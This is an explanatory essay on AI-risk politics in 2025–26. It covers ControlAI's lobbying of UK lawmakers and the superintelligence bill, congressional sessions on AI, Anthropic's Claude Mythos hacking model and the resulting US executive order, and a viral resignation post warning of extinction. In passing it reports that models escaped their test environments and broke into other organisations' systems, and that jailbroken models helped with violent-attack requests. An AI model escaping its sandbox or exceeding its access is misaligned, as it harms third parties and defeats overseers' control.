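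By May 2025 about one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez had met were signing. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez's later account, counts 140 introductory briefings up to February 2026, all but 14 of them with politicians in person. lgonza gives 125 signatories by 5 May 2026 and more than 160 meetings. Of the signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Those in the Commons made up about 7% of MPs.

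By then about half of the politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 80 signatures, so some 45 people presumably signed by email or had made up their minds before the meeting began. This fits García Martínez's account of the campaign's growth. The first ten supporters were the hardest to win, and the next thirty or forty came steadily, one briefing after another. After that, supporters introduced their colleagues and names came in faster. Kuran and Sunstein describe the same mechanism in availability cascades. Each signature makes the next one safer, so later signatures are weaker evidence of private conviction than early ones.

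Party mattered less than she had expected. She noticed more difference between politicians with a background in computing, or an interest in problems that countries have to solve together, such as climate change, and those with neither. The signatories include the former AI minister Viscount Camrose, the former Labour defence secretary Des Browne, the Green MP Carla Denyer and the Bishop of Oxford.

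The lawmakers don't all want the same thing. Baroness Berger, a former Labour MP who is leading the campaign, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success would mean official recognition of the threat, with guardrails, and "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI. Britain could build better models for its hospitals and still ban superintelligence. But a government could also make the investment, call it security policy and do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction.

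### From signatures to a bill

MPs debated AI safety on 10 December 2025 in Westminster Hall, a secondary chamber where they cannot vote (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Debate*, 2025). The debate cannot be credited to ControlAI alone, because Iqbal Mohamed, the MP who secured it, is not among the supporters listed on the group's website. ControlAI's influence is easier to see in the House of Lords, which held two debates in January 2026 that touched on superintelligence. On 8 January, a peer set out almost the same aims as ControlAI, urging the government to recognise an extinction threat, prevent the development of superintelligence on British soil and champion an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

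In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, who had signed the statement, drafted an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill with the group's help. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and would require the minister to report on possible causes of such an emergency, including superintelligence. According to lgonza, this was the first proposal to the UK Parliament for binding powers designed for an AI catastrophe. The Commons had not considered it by early May.

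Ministers had other priorities. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that a minister, asked about AI legislation in the Lords on 16 July, pointed to a forthcoming "regulation for growth Bill" and to the AI Security Institute. But the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, appointed an AI minister who attends cabinet.

On 8 September Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had written with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. The bill would ban any AI system that could seriously damage British security because it can displace or bypass human authorities. Regulators could hardly tell whether a system met that description before it was built, which may be why the bill also provides for monitoring and restricting precursors. The penalties include fines and prison, and the government would have a duty to seek a worldwide ban, according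 to *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* by the law firm Pinsent Masons. The firm adds that private members' bills, which individual MPs introduce without government backing, very rarely become law.

The government declined to support Sobel's bill, though Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that ministers were "exploring" narrower measures on national security. Three days after Sobel introduced the bill, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to back it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). In May, 93 members of the two Houses had supported the milder statement. The two lists may not overlap completely, but judging by the numbers, many supporters seem to have stayed when the request changed from regulation to a ban. The bill's second reading was due on 13 November.

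The campaign moved from attention to formal proposals in about two years with three people, which is impressive. lgonza finds that it gathered names at least about as fast as any of eight other British campaigns. That comparison counts from December 2024, though García Martínez dates the first briefings to September. It also measures recruitment, which is a poor guide to whether a law will pass. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, won the support of 246 parliamentarians in five and a half years without getting its bill into law. Friends of the Earth won a climate change act in three and a half years with the support of 412 MPs. It also had about 200,000 people writing to their MPs and more than a hundred allied organisations, and most politicians already accepted that the problem was real.

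ControlAI has also concentrated on people with limited power. In Britain the government controls most of the parliamentary timetable, and ministers mostly hear from industry. Official records show that ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with companies and their allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI, although its staff have also briefed the prime minister's office. At the department responsible for AI, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. Meeting companies is part of a minister's job, but the imbalance helps explain why the government can fail to act when more than a hundred politicians ask it to.

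ControlAI has taken its method abroad. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, reports in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (2026) that the group had briefed 279 lawmakers across several countries by March 2026, and credits this work with a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. Miotti wrote the report partly to attract donors. In the United States, the group had met 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 offices by May.

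### Two sessions in Congress

Members of Congress also heard about the danger at a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power", which a House Oversight subcommittee held with company executives and academics on 16 April 2026. It got little notice because Congress was also arguing about the war with Iran and government surveillance. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office, reproduces an account of the discussion, in which many members worried about Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company had judged too good at hacking for general release.

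Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel believed "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied that he didn't think AI would kill us but that the government should seriously fund safety research. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress neglected national security. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith in Congress to set sensible limits before "the house is on fire". Others raised different concerns, including sexual deepfakes and chatbots handling government data. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

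Three years earlier, people in the White House briefing room had laughed at a question about everyone dying. Now a conservative Republican asked much the same question seriously, and nobody seems to have laughed. But he got no agreed answer, and the members' concerns were too varied to suggest any one bill.

Six days later the House Homeland Security Committee invited all members of the House to a closed-door demonstration. Researchers from a centre run by the Department of Homeland Security let them use AI models with their safeguards removed. Nickel (2026) reported in *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of ‘jailbroken’ AI* that these models helped with requests about violent attacks, while an ordinary commercial model refused them. The committee's Republican chairman, Andrew Garbarino, got an answer to a dangerous question in under three seconds. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called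 it "really scary".

Members could see this danger, unlike a future extinction, by typing a question and seeing the result. They saw misuse of AI rather than loss of control, so a member who left alarmed might want stricter policing of terrorists or limits on downloadable models and never think about superintelligence. The following week, OpenAI and Anthropic met the committee about their hacking-capable models. In his statement to Axios for *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026), Garbarino talked about defending the country and protecting American AI from China.

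### Briefings compared with headlines

A briefing gives a politician time to object and an advocate time to understand the objection. A headline could not have addressed the objection of the man who trusted company boards. Briefings also depend less on the news. Berger told Ahmed that in July 2026 she had to scroll a long way to find reports that an OpenAI agent had escaped its test area and attacked another company. Advocates can win over politicians even while the public loses interest, which matters because a Seismic Foundation survey found that public concern about losing control of AI was falling sharply.

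The privacy of briefings also has drawbacks, because a politician usually hears one side and few outsiders can check what the advocate said. A backbencher risks very little by signing if the government never has to respond. Mass coverage explains the issue less well, but it can make voters care, and voters can punish a politician who signs and then does nothing.

Recorded votes would be better evidence of a lasting effect, especially votes in which Labour signatories defied their party's leaders. Another test is whether support survives an election. The Conservative Environment Network had more than 130 MPs at its peak and 49 after the 2024 election. Researchers could also compare the speeches and parliamentary questions of members whom ControlAI briefed early with those of similar members it briefed later, to see whether the early group kept raising the subject unprompted. If ControlAI chose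 the order at random, the comparison would be close to an experiment.

Camrose signed after he had stopped being minister for AI, and the 15 former ministers who wrote to Burnham no longer had to defend government policy. If a signatory joined the government and still pressed for the ban, that would be much better evidence that the briefings had worked.

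## The Claude Mythos announcement and the June 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic warned of a danger that banks and security agencies could check for themselves, unlike the one ControlAI had described to politicians, which nobody can observe yet. The company had trained Claude Mythos Preview, a model better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and had decided not to release it to the public. Eight weeks later Donald Trump, who had revoked Biden's AI order, signed his own order on AI and cybersecurity.

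### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes thousands of serious flaws that Mythos had found in a few weeks, nearly all without human guidance. Every major operating system and web browser had some. One flaw had remained for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Anthropic published technical details only of flaws that maintainers had already fixed.

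Anthropic limited access because criminals or hostile states could use the same skill to attack hospitals, banks or power grids, and it didn't yet have safeguards that would block such requests. It also expected other developers to catch up soon and wanted defenders to have a head start. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, got the model at launch, along with more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use.

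The announcement warns about people misusing AI. It doesn't mention extinction or loss of control, and the damage it describes would fall well short of ending humanity.

### Whether it was marketing

When a company calls its product too dangerous to release, it also advertises how good the product is. In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", an accusation the law firm Jones Walker quotes in its account of the order. Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, called the model "much-hyped" and pointed out that British government tests could not establish whether it could attack well-defended systems.

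Those same tests are the best evidence that the ability was real. Britain's AI Security Institute had been testing models' hacking skills since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier models without relying on Anthropic's word. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports "a step up", with significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. In February 2026 the institute had estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both beat that trend, and a newer version of Mythos became the first model to complete all the institute's simulated attacks, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

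OpenAI had a commercial reason to call the warning overblown, but it limited access to its own most capable hacking model. A cynical reading is that it could have been copying a successful sales tactic. Simon Willison, an independent developer with no such commercial interest, concluded on the day of the announcement that Anthropic's restriction on Claude Mythos sounded necessary (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

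The announcement was probably also good marketing. Anthropic planned to charge its partners once their free use ran out, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, got a meeting at the White House because of the model. But the main claim, that AI had become much better at hacking, was true, and the sceptics' point about well-defended networks only limits it.

### Banks, security agencies and Congress

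In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest banks to an urgent meeting. "This new Anthropic model is very powerful," Bessent explained afterwards (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*). Officials urged the banks to try Mythos on their own systems, and the Miami Herald listed JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and Citigroup among those doing so.

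British ministers named Mythos in an open letter to business leaders on 15 April, which the blog Avian Flu Diary (2026) reproduces. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform hacking. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). Even that timeline may have been too long, since CyberScoop noted that people could already get models capable of exploiting weaknesses, including older commercial models and free downloads.

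Members of Congress mostly responded to Mythos by backing policies they already supported. In Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, Ted Cruz, who had led the attempt to stop state AI laws, acknowledged "very real downside risks" but still wanted to preempt those laws. Josh Hawley promoted his and Richard Blumenthal's bill for a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, doubted that every company would have timed a release as responsibly as Anthropic.

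### The administration changes its mind, twice

Fourteen months after his Paris speech, JD Vance told the heads of the big AI companies that attacks using the new models could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, and that local governments weren't equipped to handle them. "We all need to work together on this," he said, according to The Wall Street Journal's *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*. The White House also asked Anthropic not to give Mythos to more organisations for now.

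On 6 May Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, said that the administration was studying an order that would require developers to prove such models safe before releasing them, "just like an FDA drug". The FDA can keep a drug off the market, so this would have been far stricter than anything in Biden's order. Allies of the administration objected, and the next draft was much weaker, only asking developers to volunteer their models for review up to 90 days before release.

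The White House invited company leaders to a signing on 21 May but called it off about three hours beforehand, when some of them were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, rang Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly told him the industry feared that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing requirement and let China take the lead. Trump told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead.

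Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles and national cyber director Sean Cairncross revived the order over the next twelve days. Executives at several large AI companies helped by telling officials that models would keep getting more powerful and that the White House couldn't postpone a decision forever. Trump signed the order on 2 June without a ceremony.

WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reported that the main change cut the review period from 90 days to 30. A day after the signing, Bessent told the Senate that the only change was to the deadline for setting up a new office, which was also cut from 90 days to 30. Warner, who had seen a draft, remembered it as "stronger than strictly voluntary" (FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026)). WIRED's version is more likely to be right, because the leaked draft that Frazier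 and Rozenshtein analysed had a 90-day review. That draft already ruled out compulsory licensing, so Warner may have seen an earlier one.

### What the order requires

Most of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) concerns the government's own defences.

| Who acts | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Department of War (the Pentagon) and the Committee on National Security Systems | Prioritise the defence of military and national security systems | 30 days |
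| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Issue binding directives to civilian agencies; help rural hospitals, community banks and utilities get defensive tools | 30 days |
| Treasury, with CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) | Set up a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate the search for flaws and their repair | 30 days |
| Treasury, NSA and CISA | Create a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary review for developers | 60 days |
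| Attorney General | Prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers | None |

The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" who get the model early. Just Security points out that the 30-day period runs before release to the trusted partners, who might then have the model to themselves indefinitely. Many reports instead described it as 30 days before public release.

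A developer can refuse all of this. The order expressly denies officials any authority to create a compulsory licence, and the White House insisted that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models", according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026). Unlike Biden's order, it binds only federal agencies, not companies.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the administration imposed mandatory restrictions anyway. The Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's most capable models, and the company took the models offline. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that the White House had threatened the controls after learning that an organisation abroad with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. The toughest measure of the episode therefore came from trade law, which required no new process and no agreement on how to test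 a model. By October Anthropic was offering a later version of Mythos to vetted security professionals.

The order proved difficult to carry out. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote in June about reports that officials had told the government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to stop publishing its findings (Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)). In August, just after the 60-day deadline, Warner and four other Democratic senators were still asking basic questions about how the voluntary review would work.

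### What Jim Banks wanted to add

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had tried to widen the discussion before Trump signed the order. In a letter of 13 May, he called Mythos "only one example of a much broader challenge" and wrote that nobody had settled whether people can keep powerful AI systems under control (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight*, 2026). He asked how the government would test for loss of control and for AI that can do AI research, and what it would do if a company declined to share information voluntarily.

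Three days after the order, Banks wrote again to support it, but he wanted agencies to make the voluntary tests account for the possibility that AI could improve itself without human intervention, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026). Most extinction warnings centre on this ability. Banks did not want to prevent it, however. In his May letter, he wrote that America must build AI that outdoes people at AI research before China does, and he rejected an arms-control treaty on the grounds that China would cheat.

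The order's tests cover only cyber abilities. In August, after test models had broken into outside systems, Banks was still asking Bessent when companies expected AI to substantially speed up AI research. He also asked how any oversight would apply to models that companies use internally and never release.

### Whether the announcement caused the order

Officials linked the order to Mythos. MeriTalk reported that Hassett expected the order to apply to Mythos first. Bessent had named the model when he explained the bank meeting. The order's text doesn't mention Mythos, but it focuses on the ability Anthropic had described.

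The public announcement may have mattered less than the model itself. Vance and Bessent questioned AI executives about security a week before the announcement, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), and Anthropic had been discussing Mythos with officials privately. Publicity probably mattered more after 21 May, by making the issue harder to drop.

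Other factors also pushed the government towards the order. Banks had worried for years about losing the Federal Reserve's payment systems, one of which carried more than $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) found that the banks' warnings helped draw Bessent into AI policy. The clearinghouse resembles a centre that the White House had recommended in its 2025 action plan, and AI companies had already agreed to let the government test models before release. GPT-5.5 had similar abilities to Mythos, so officials would have faced the problem within months even if Anthropic had said nothing about its model. Mythos probably explains why Trump acted when he did and why the order was about hacking.

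The administration was receptive despite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Early in 2026, talks broke down over limits Anthropic wanted on military use of its AI. The government then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries, and considered an order to remove Anthropic's products from all federal systems (Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026)). By late April, the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the label and use Mythos. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, called the model a "separate national security moment" while the label was still in place.

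Officials who were fighting Anthropic in court believed its warning, even though they had an incentive to dismiss it as hype. Their belief is better evidence of the warning's strength than praise from the company's allies would be.

### Why this warning got an order

One explanation is that policymakers who oppose regulation will still act on a warning if it involves a specific capability, identifiable victims and an agency already responsible for protecting them. Mythos could break into software, the potential victims included banks and hospitals, and the Treasury, CISA and the NSA already had duties to protect them. In the same weeks, Banks sent his letters to the same administration. His questions about self-improving AI concerned a capability with no present victim, and the order included none of them.

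Opponents of the order seem to have understood the difference between a hacking problem and an extinction risk, and to have associated the two as a way to discredit the response to the hacking problem. Sacks complained on his podcast that people were treating Mythos "like some existential threat", and a source quoted by Frazier and Rozenshtein dismissed the May draft as "just something doomers wanted".

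But the explanation is incomplete, because warnings about AI-assisted biological weapons also name a capability, victims and responsible agencies, and the order includes no tests for that capability. With Mythos, officials had a working model and bankers who could try it on their own systems. Responsibility was also less settled than the explanation implies. Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, asked at a House hearing why the Treasury would run the clearinghouse when CISA already did this kind of work. Bessent's interest in the subject seems to have mattered more than the existing division of duties between agencies.

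The government also wanted the model. Tech Policy Press reported that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for American intelligence agencies not to have early access to advanced AI. A system that finds flaws in software is dangerous to banks but useful to the NSA, so a review that gives the agency first use of it has supporters who care little about safety. Those supporters get no comparable benefit from a warning that nobody may be able to control a future AI.

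## The resignation post of September 2026 and why it spread

Trump's order on AI and hacking did not address the fear that people could lose control of AI altogether. That fear reached its largest audience yet three months later, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic after four months there and explained why on X. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a new model learns from vast amounts of data, and had spent most of the previous three years at OpenAI.

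OpenAI's leaders had given their own warnings only days before. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expected AI systems to drive more of their own development over the next few years and called for "extreme caution". According to Turing Post, OpenAI acknowledged that it didn't yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. People shared Coxon's thread rather than these warnings, although Pachocki was far more senior than Coxon.

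### Four days in September

On Tuesday 8 September, shortly before 8 p.m. on the US east coast, the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive about Coxon's resignation. He posted his thread 18 minutes later, according to the personal blog essay *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). In the first of seven posts he wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". In the third he wrote that AI developers sincerely feared their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who sound sensible in the press express fear in private. He thought Anthropic understood the stakes but had talked itself into racing because it believed nobody else would act responsibly. He added that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

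Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out. He didn't accuse either company of faking that work.

Several people still at Anthropic agreed with Coxon that night. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He also wrote that the risk from present models was low, but this got much less attention. Samuel Marks, another safety lead, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Joe Benton, a researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly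 accurate".

By Wednesday the story was on television. Coxon spoke to Bret Baier on Fox News and Anderson Cooper on CNN. TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) reports that he told Cooper that today's models don't threaten civilisation, but that he was afraid of how fast AI was improving itself. On the BBC, Geoffrey Hinton said 10% was not an unreasonable estimate of the risk of extinction. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously, and somebody created a Wikipedia article about him.

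On Thursday the post passed 150 million views. By then, politicians in both American parties had called for action, while the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told a defence conference that it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop". By Friday Zeteo had collected similar warnings from eight other researchers, six of whom still worked at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. These eight chose to speak, so their views don't show what most staff think. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, guessed in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026) that a substantial group at the labs shares Coxon's views, but he wasn't sure it was a majority.

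The last endorsement came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company Coxon had left. On 13 September he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Amodei accepted Coxon's diagnosis but not the remedy Coxon had suggested, a halt to training. In an essay published a day earlier, he had supported pacing AI development but wrote that this did not mean halting training.

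### What the view count measures

Coxon's post had 142 million views after about 36 hours, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Mrinank Sharma's departure from Anthropic in February 2026 drew roughly 1 million in 48 hours. By 13 September Coxon's post had reached 169 million views, 28 times the 6.1 million that Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI drew in 2024.

Journalists quickly began reporting views as if they were people or accounts. Huamani (2026) wrote in the Associated Press article *‘Gambling with our lives’* that the posts had reached "more than 100 million people overnight", and Lichtenberg wrote of more than 100 million accounts. X counts a view each time a post appears on someone's screen, whether or not they read it, and one person can add several views. Fewer people therefore saw the post than it had views, and fewer still read it.

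The view count also covers only the first post, in which Coxon wrote about gambling with lives but didn't mention extinction. People came across the claim that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade only if they opened the thread or heard about it elsewhere. Many did hear about it elsewhere, and the count excludes people who learned of Coxon from television.

Reposts measure interest better than views do, because a person has to decide to repost. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces the post as it stood on about 15 September, with 791,000 likes, 164,000 reposts and 19,900 replies. That is one like for every 214 views and one repost for every 1,030. Sharma's post had about 5,000 reposts, or one for every 200 views. Coxon got about 33 times as many reposts as Sharma, which is still a large gap but much smaller than the gap in views. X seems to have shown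 Coxon's post to many people who scrolled past it.

Most of the views came early. Axios reported more than 115 million on Wednesday, about two-thirds of the eventual total. The post had 167 million views on Saturday, when *What will actually cause AI to ‘kill all humans’* (Geudens, 2026) reproduced it, and it gained only about 2 million more over the next three days.

### Why this warning and not the others

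Of the three resignation posts, Coxon's was the easiest to grasp. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which sounds like a dispute about one company's priorities. Sharma's letter, quoted in Armageddon Prose's *Anthropic ‘Head of the Safeguards Research Team’ Resigns*, said the world was in peril, but "not just from AI". Coxon told readers that they could die and roughly when. That must have helped the post spread, although reporters at the White House had laughed at Eliezer Yudkowsky's even blunter warning in TIME in 2023.

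#### Data centres and electricity bills

Lichtenberg favours the explanation that the public had turned against the industry for other reasons. When Hinton left Google in 2023, data centres weren't a political issue. Three organisations that track opinion date the change to February and March 2026, when Americans went from an even three-way split on data centres to majority opposition. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey disagreed that building them rapidly was a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. Gallup and the Economist/YouGov poll both found at least 71% opposed to a data centre in their own area, making data centres less popular than nuclear plants. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year.

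Sharma's resignation is a problem for this theory. He left at almost the moment opinion turned, yet his post got about a sixth as many views as Leike's, which appeared when hardly anyone objected to data centres. This could be because anger takes months to build, but pollsters asked about power bills and local construction, not about why people shared a post about extinction. Hostility to data centres probably made people more willing to believe the worst of AI companies, and it gave politicians a popular reason to join in, but it does less to explain what happened on X in a single night.

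#### The July incidents

Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* reports that when Wired asked Coxon why his warning had drawn so much attention, he pointed to recent cases of models escaping their test environments. In late July, OpenAI and then Anthropic had disclosed that models had escaped during testing and broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies paused some of their tests while they added safeguards.

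The timing of these incidents fits much better than that of data centres, because they happened between Sharma's post and Coxon's. They also gave people a real example of a system doing something its makers hadn't intended and didn't notice. Some lawmakers were already worried before Coxon's post. On 10 August, 19 House Democrats (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) called the incidents a possible "canary in the coal mine" and asked the Speaker for immediate public hearings with the heads of the AI companies.

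However, the incidents were already six weeks old when Coxon posted, and they hadn't caused a comparable panic. The delay may be partly due to how the facts came out. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, note that people learned only in August that things were much worse than the first announcements had implied. By September the public had an example of AI out of control, but no single person or sentence to associate with it until Coxon posted.

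#### The employees' letter

The July letter from employees of the AI companies had far more authority than Coxon did. It had more than 1,100 signatures at first and about 1,400 by September. *DW11's Shortform* (DW11, 2026), a series of notes on the forum LessWrong, lists OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, Meta's chief scientist and several Anthropic co-founders among the signatories, but no chief executives. If rank and numbers made a warning spread, the letter should have spread much further than Coxon's warning.

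The letter's wording was much less alarming. The signatories asked the government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, which people were unlikely to repeat to their friends. The letter probably mattered more because it made it safer for staff to speak. An employee who had already signed a public request for slower development, along with a thousand colleagues and some of the bosses, risked less by agreeing with Coxon in September.

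#### Confirmation from inside

paddo thinks the replies made the difference. When researchers resigned in earlier years, their colleagues mostly kept quiet in public. This time a serving head of alignment science agreed and attached a number. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the result a preference cascade, in which people voice a view they had kept private once they see others doing so. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, also found the responses from serving staff more shocking than the resignation, since former employees had made such claims before.

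The press coverage supports this. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) took its headline from Hubinger and mentioned the resignation second. An editor can dismiss a departing junior employee as disgruntled more easily than someone who is still employed to prevent the catastrophe.

paddo goes too far, though, in crediting the replies with the whole difference between Coxon's reach and Leike's. Hubinger may have replied because the thread was already spreading, and without an hourly count of views nobody can separate the effect of his reply from the thread's own momentum. The July letter also came from serving insiders, and it didn't set off anything like this. What was new in September was an insider who wrote "kill all humans" and gave odds.

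#### Chance

Lichtenberg says luck may also have played a part. Cascades often begin with something arbitrary, such as which accounts share a post first or when an algorithm picks it up, and then people copy one another. Coxon's account had hardly been used before, and Elon Musk, who owns X, reportedly said nothing like this had ever happened with such an account. On the same day, the podcaster Joe Rogan released an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*. Lambert believes nobody, including Coxon, knew how far the thread would spread.

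The July incidents and Hubinger's reply seem to be the best explanations for why the warning became national news. The explanations that can be tested account for why some warning was likely to get wide attention that autumn, but not for 169 million views. The view count probably owes a lot to chance, and a similar thread a week earlier might have got 5 million, though luck is hard to test for with one case.

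### The case against Coxon

Critics objected first that Coxon had revealed nothing. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" without evidence of specific negligence, and predicted this would lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon wasn't blowing the whistle on either company, because he hadn't disclosed anything private about how they work. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) wanted screenshots, emails and examples of leaders ignoring warning signs.

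They are right about the thread. Coxon conceded that he wasn't exposing any secrets about what industry leaders believe. He also told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but worried about what the pressure to race would do later. That is hard to reconcile with his claim that "neither company is acting responsibly", unless he thinks that building such systems in a race is reckless however carefully a company does it. He probably does think so, but many readers must have assumed he had seen something worse.

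The criticism does less to weaken his main factual claim, which was about what people at the labs believe. Hubinger and Marks confirmed that claim from their own knowledge. Forlini, who shared much of the frustration, thought a post with little detail might even make it easier for other employees to speak, because they wouldn't feel they had to prove a case.

In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) argues more basically that "AI" is far too imprecise a term for a discussion of extinction. He treats risk as a product of a hazard, the value of what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable that is. The exposure here is clear enough, since it includes everyone alive and everyone who might have lived later, but the hazard is just "AI". Hubinger narrowed it to superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement. But neither he nor Coxon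 explained in those posts how such a system would kill everyone, and the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who takes cyberattacks and disinformation seriously, said he knew of no realistic scenario in which it could.

#### Four months in the job

The political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that Coxon could reach such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job". Coxon said he had worked there for four months, which is more credible because it matches what he told Axios about his shares. Employees have to stay six months before their first shares become theirs to keep, and he left two months short of that.

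Coxon had only four months in which to judge the company's culture, and he had worked on pretraining rather than safety. But he had been at OpenAI since 2023 and had worked on GPT-4o, one of its best-known models. His short tenure also matters little because people with longer service, such as Hubinger, agree with him.

#### A planned launch

The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, called the episode "an op" in an opinion piece that relies on the Journal's exclusive and on research by Parker Thayer. Thayer found that officers of Encode, the AI Policy Network and the AI Futures Project, three organisations that want AI restricted, had shared the thread within 15 minutes. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, has given money to all three groups or their affiliates on the advice of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres (2026), whose politics are very different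 from the Daily Wire's, also saw what appeared to be a coordinated effort.

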